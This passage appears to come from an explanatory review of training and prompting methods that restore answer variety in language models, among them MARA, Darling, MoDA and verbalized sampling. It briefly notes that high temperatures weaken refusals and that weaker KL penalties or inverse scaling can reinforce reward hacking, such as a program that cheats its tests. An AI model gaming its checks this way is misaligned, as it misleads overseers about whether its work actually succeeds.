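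High temperatures can also weaken refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, internal features associated with refusal were active less often in the first few tokens at a temperature of 2 than at 1. On prompts that models answered harmlessly at temperature 0, sampling at temperature 2 produced harmful text only 0.72 to 1.40 per cent of the time, so the main danger is prompts the model would normally refuse. The paper's method checks whether the model's answer at temperature 0 opens with a refusal and, if so, keeps that opening. A few tokens are enough because refusals are so alike. Of Qwen's 91 refusals of harmful prompts, 87 began with the same words. Lower temperatures don't guarantee consistent refusals either. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts at temperatures from 0 to 1, and reports that refusals varied with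 temperature and random seed.

Some RLVR recipes weaken the KL penalty instead, so training can move further from the base model. According to *SAGE*, this can improve pass@k but often leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues for replacing the usual penalty with other f-divergences to stop pass@k from falling. Such a change might help a model solve more problems, but Xiao and colleagues' proof implies that an uneven reference model would still distort the balance between answers.

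### Preference matching

To make a model's answers follow the split in people's preferences, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for each answer y. Averaged over all answers, this bonus is the entropy, so training maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − Σ π(y) log π(y).

Apart from a constant, this is the KL-penalized objective with β = 1 and a reference model that finds every answer equally likely. The optimum is therefore

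π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all answers y′. If raters split 51 to 49 between two answers, the model gives those answers in the same ratio.

If the method treats all answers as equally likely at the start, meaningless strings could together take up much of the probability, even if each earns a low reward, because they vastly outnumber sensible sentences. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply it only to answers that resemble natural language. They measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, where a lower value means a closer match. Compared with standard RLHF, their method lowered it from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This KL divergence does not measure whether the answers are better or safer.

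Matching raters' preferences more closely can make a model less safe. In the four-answer example, a reward gap of 1 means that 73 per cent of raters prefer the rare honest answer to the falsehood. A model trained by preference matching would then give the falsehood 14 per cent of the time and the harmful answer 5 per cent. The method suits questions of taste better. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant owner choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, who needs to know whether 20 or 90 per cent of customers want the vegan one.

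### Inverse probability scaling

Plain reward training reinforces an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, which is why common answers pull ahead. Sinha and colleagues cancel this effect by dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. In their simplified model, the score of outcome i then changes at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢ · Σ rₖ,

where the sum runs over all outcomes. It stops changing when pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ, so each outcome ends up with a probability proportional to its reward.

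In GRPO, the algorithm estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in the group. Suppose five of eight solutions correctly use algebra, one correctly uses geometry, and two are wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of 0.58. With inverse scaling, each algebraic solution gets a reward of 1 ÷ (5/8) = 1.6, the geometric one gets 1 ÷ (1/8) = 8, and the wrong ones get 0. The average reward is 2, so the advantages are 2.54 for geometry, −0.17 for algebra and −0.85 for the wrong solutions. Training now slightly discourages algebra, although it is correct, until the two methods are equally common.

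Sinha and colleagues tested inverse scaling in a grid world with several equally rewarded regions, where they knew the ideal distribution. In two dimensions, GRPO went almost entirely to one region even with an entropy bonus, and its distance from the ideal distribution was 0.028. Inverse scaling reached all the regions and reduced the distance to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. They also tested it on molecule design and on HypoSpace, a set of problems in which a language model must give several different valid hypotheses. They report less collapse there, with performance at least as good as the baseline's. None of these tests measures false or harmful text.

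Inverse scaling works best when wrong answers earn 0 reward, as in RLVR, because they then get no probability at the optimum. With graded rewards, an answer that earns half the best answer's reward keeps half as much probability as the best answer. A flawed check is a greater danger. If a rare program cheats the tests and earns full reward, its rarity makes inverse scaling reinforce it more strongly than ordinary GRPO would.

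Inverse scaling also depends on recognizing when two answers are the same. Two essays are almost never identical, so in a group of eight, each would count as a separate outcome with a probability of 1/8. The scaling would then multiply every reward by the same factor, which GRPO would cancel when it standardizes the rewards. Inverse scaling would affect essays only if the program first grouped them by content.

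### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and adjust the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. They call this mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. Take two equally good answers to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10. The usual optimum multiplies their 5 to 1 ratio by exp([r(common) − r(rare)] / β). For the answers to be equally likely, the result must be 1, and taking logarithms gives

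r(rare) − r(common) = β · ln 5.

At β = 0.1, the rare answer needs about 0.16 more reward. If both answers originally had a reward of 1, the rare one's reward must rise to about 1.16.

During training, MARA looks at a batch of answers and picks out those whose reward reaches a threshold τ. The one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z. Every answer y above the threshold then earns

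r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)],

while answers below the threshold keep their original reward. The formula starts from the anchor's reward, so it also removes small reward gaps between good answers.

If the common honest answer has a reward of 1.1 and the rare one has a reward of 1, a threshold of 1 makes the common answer the anchor and raises the rare one's reward to 1.26. At β = 0.1, each honest answer then has a probability of almost exactly 50 per cent. The falsehood's probability falls by about half, to 0.0006 per cent, because the good answers' total reward is higher. A temperature of 2 or a β of 0.5 evens out the good answers less and makes the bad ones more common.

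This depends on τ, the threshold separating good answers from bad ones. If the reward model mistakenly scored the harmful answer above τ, MARA would give it a third of the probability, even though the reference model gives it only 2 per cent. When rewards have no natural cut-off, GX-Chen and colleagues set τ at an upper percentile of the rewards in the batch, so some answers pass even if all are poor.

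MARA also makes individual texts equally likely, rather than kinds of answer. If a hundred acceptable solutions use algebra and ten use geometry, a model that gives each solution the same probability will still use algebra ten times as often. Balancing the methods would require grouping the texts first, as with inverse scaling.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, with and without automatically checked rewards, and on a model that designs molecules. They report more variety with no loss of quality, with either a reverse or a forward KL penalty. This claim does not cover how often the models gave harmful answers.

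### Rewarding difference as well as quality

Another approach rewards answers for differing from others to the same prompt. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing which pairs of answers a model learns from. Its method, DivPO, samples a pool of answers to each prompt, then picks a good but rare answer as the preferred one and a worse but common answer as the rejected one. Compared with standard training, this increased variety by 74.6 per cent in stories and 45.6 per cent in the attributes of invented people, while a judge preferred the models' answers about as often.

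*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a reinforcement learning method that rewards answers for both quality and diversity. A classifier decides whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of other answers in the group that differ from it, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity score. For example, if a model writes four jokes about programming and two rely on the double meaning of "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three and has a diversity score of 2/3. The other two jokes each score 1. A "bug" joke with a quality of 0.9 would then get a reward of 0.6, while one of the other jokes would get 0.8 if its quality were 0.8, but only 0.2 if its quality were 0.2.

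The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts with Darling and other methods. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed competitor, using GPT-4o as the judge. They measured variety with NoveltyBench, which counts distinct answers per prompt.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
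| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Darling had the highest win rate and kept the variety of the starting model, which had already been post-trained. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it also beat GRPO on both variety and win rate. On competition mathematics, where the quality reward was an automatic check, it had higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO.

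Darling's classifier learned from the same human judgements as the benchmark's classifier, so the benchmark's count of distinct answers partly measures what Darling trains for. One published example also shows a possible drawback. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said that no reasoning was needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After Darling training, the model named three different shops in four answers, but it followed each name with a long justification. The benchmarks for general requests and mathematics do not test whether training affected refusals of harmful requests.

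#### Training separate modes

A method that always encourages variety can add it where it is unwanted, such as in answers to a question about Einstein's birthday. *Forty Shades of Blue* proposes mode-conditioned diversity alignment, or MoDA, which lets the user choose whether to get varied answers. During training, the system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, for example "You are role 3". The roles have no description, and the model learns to answer differently in each. After training, a program can request answers from several roles to get a varied set, or leave the role out to get one ordinary answer.

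Each answer earns a quality reward, plus a diversity reward for its distance from the most similar answer by another role. Using the nearest answer matters because one eccentric answer could otherwise raise the average distance while the other five remained the same. An answer earns the diversity reward only if its quality reaches a threshold set by five answers from the original model:

threshold = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score).

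If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5, so an unusual answer that scores 3 gets no credit for being unusual. Further penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role, which are all easy ways to make answers look different.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way. When they asked it 100 times to name a shade of blue, using the different roles, it named 40 shades, compared with 18 for the original model. On four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, the embedding distance between answers rose by 155.5 per cent. Training directly rewarded embedding distance, which is closely related to the effective number of answers, so it also partly explains the 94 per cent rise in that number. Average accuracy on seven general tests was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's.

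One of those seven tests is TruthfulQA, but none of the 11 tests in the full set measures responses to harmful requests. The quality threshold would protect against harmful answers only if the reward model gave them low scores. The threshold is also relative to the original model, so it is low where that model's answers are poor.

### Setting the mix of views on contested questions

A model can vary its answers about jokes or wallets without anyone judging which answers deserve more probability, but on contested questions someone has to decide how often each view should appear. Preference matching leaves that decision to the raters, while an even split would show a fringe view as often as a common one.

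In stance-distribution matching, a method from Dierking and colleagues, the developer sets a pluralism target, which is how often each view should appear in a model's answers to a certain kind of prompt. Training then maximizes the usual KL-penalized reward while keeping the actual mix of views close to the target. They prove that the optimum differs from RLHF's only in the total probability of each view, so answers within a view keep the relative probabilities that RLHF would give them.

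Suppose that, after ideal RLHF, a model asked to plan a holiday writes a detailed itinerary 95 per cent of the time and a loose plan 5 per cent of the time, and the target is 60 to 40. If training matches the target exactly, it multiplies the probability of every detailed itinerary by about 0.63 and of every loose plan by 8. The probability of a badly written loose plan relative to a good one does not change.

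Another language model classifies each answer by the view it expresses, and an algorithm similar to PPO adjusts the probabilities. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, the method raised the reward on one dimension of cultural values while moving the default mix of views on another dimension closer to its target. The experiments tested whether a developer can control the mix, but not whether the chosen mix is fair.

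Developers cannot choose a target from data alone. A developer could copy the results of a national survey, but a model used in many countries has no obvious population to match. Someone must also decide which questions count as contested. If the target included the false claim that the Danube flows through France, the method would preserve that error in the model's answers. A balanced mix of answers also helps a population more than an individual, who may see only one. A user with a known preference needs a steerable model, and matching a default mix does not by itself make a model steerable.

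### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt, so unlike these training methods, it doesn't require access to a model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers to a request, each with a probability, and tell it to sample them from the full range of possible answers. In a variant, they ask only for answers with a probability below 0.10, which makes the results more unusual.

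Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever prompt it receives. If asked for a joke about coffee, it tells one particular joke, but the most typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities contains five jokes. They also argue that asking for probabilities brings the mix of responses closer to what the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its stated probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a large public pretraining corpus. Direct requests mostly produced California and Texas.

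For poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised the measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. People also rated how much the two texts in a pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table gives the average rating for direct requests and how many points each other prompt added.

| Task | Direct request | Added by a list of five | Added by verbalized sampling |
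|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | +1.10 | +1.18 |
| Poems | 1.90 | +0.17 | +0.49 |
| Stories | 2.74 | +0.02 | +0.32 |

Just asking for a list accounted for nearly all the improvement in jokes but made almost no difference for stories, where most of the gain came only with verbalized sampling.

The more varied problems also made better training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 math problems by each method and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8 per cent before fine-tuning, 30.6 after training on problems from direct requests, 34.3 with problems from lists and 36.1 with problems from verbalized sampling.

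The basic method lowered the quality of creative writing somewhat, but larger models lost less quality and gained more variety than smaller ones. Versions that had the model reason first, or continue its list over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Zhang and colleagues tested factual accuracy and safety separately and report no loss in either. The variant that requests unlikely answers deserves the closest testing, because post-training made some of those answers rare for good reason.

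*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, found no advantage for verbalized sampling over a well-worded request for a list. It measured the share of valid answers to simple questions that GPT-4o gave in 100 attempts. The share was 92.8 per cent with a plain request to generate all answers and 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. It was 76.3 per cent with a prompt in the same format but without probabilities, which suggests that the wording of the request mattered more than the probabilities. These questions have short factual answers, though, so the result may not apply to stories.

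Prompt details matter for stories too. When *Gacha Decoding* (2026) repeated the method, models wrote single sentences instead of full stories until the prompt asked for about 400 words, as the original creative-writing prompt had. One model also produced fewer answers than requested when the list was long.

#### Variety within a list and between lists

A model can write a varied list and still give different people the same list. For each creative prompt, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 texts in six lists of five and averaged the distance over all pairs. If the model wrote the same five unrelated jokes in every list, only 75 of the 435 pairs would be identical, and the variety score would still be about 83 per cent of the score for 30 unrelated jokes. GPT-4o's lists of coin flips had this problem, varying within each list but too little from one list to the next.

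Even if a model lists the same five jokes every time, a program can add variety by picking one at random. Two users would then get the same joke a fifth of the time instead of almost always. To measure how much variety the method adds beyond this, researchers could compare only texts from different lists.

### How prompting can help when the collapse is in the weights

The success of prompting seems to conflict with *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which concludes that the collapse in Olmo 3 "resides in the learned weights". Its evidence is that stopping the models from writing out their reasoning mostly failed to restore variety. If the collapse is in the weights, it is not obvious how a different prompt could help.

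The two studies measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues gave a model the same request 16 times and compared the answers, each written without seeing the others. In verbalized sampling, the model is asked for a set of answers and can see its first joke when it writes the second. The same weights can give one joke a very high probability when the request is for a single joke and still produce many jokes when the request is for five. The narrow default is "in the weights" in the sense that it doesn't come from the reasoning text, but the model can still produce other answers.

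Zhang and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family at different stages of post-training. The base model's poems scored 45.4 per cent for variety. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent throughout, roughly two-thirds of the base model's level. The model could therefore still produce much of the variety that was lost with direct requests. The missing third could include both good poems that the model can no longer write and bad poems that only the base model wrote.

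Researchers could compare the two findings directly by testing every Olmo 3 checkpoint with both verbalized sampling and repeated single requests, and having people mark which answers are acceptable. If later checkpoints still included good answers in their lists but no longer gave them in response to single requests, post-training would have changed the model's default answers but not its ability to produce the others.

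Prompting helps only people who use the right prompt, so developers who want a varied default still have to change the training. Skobelev and colleagues show that fine-tuning can bring a model's variety to the human level, given a few thousand survey responses from the population it should match. For general-purpose assistants, Karouzos and colleagues recommend SFT data from more teachers and in more styles. They base this on comparisons of existing models and have not yet tested different data mixtures directly.
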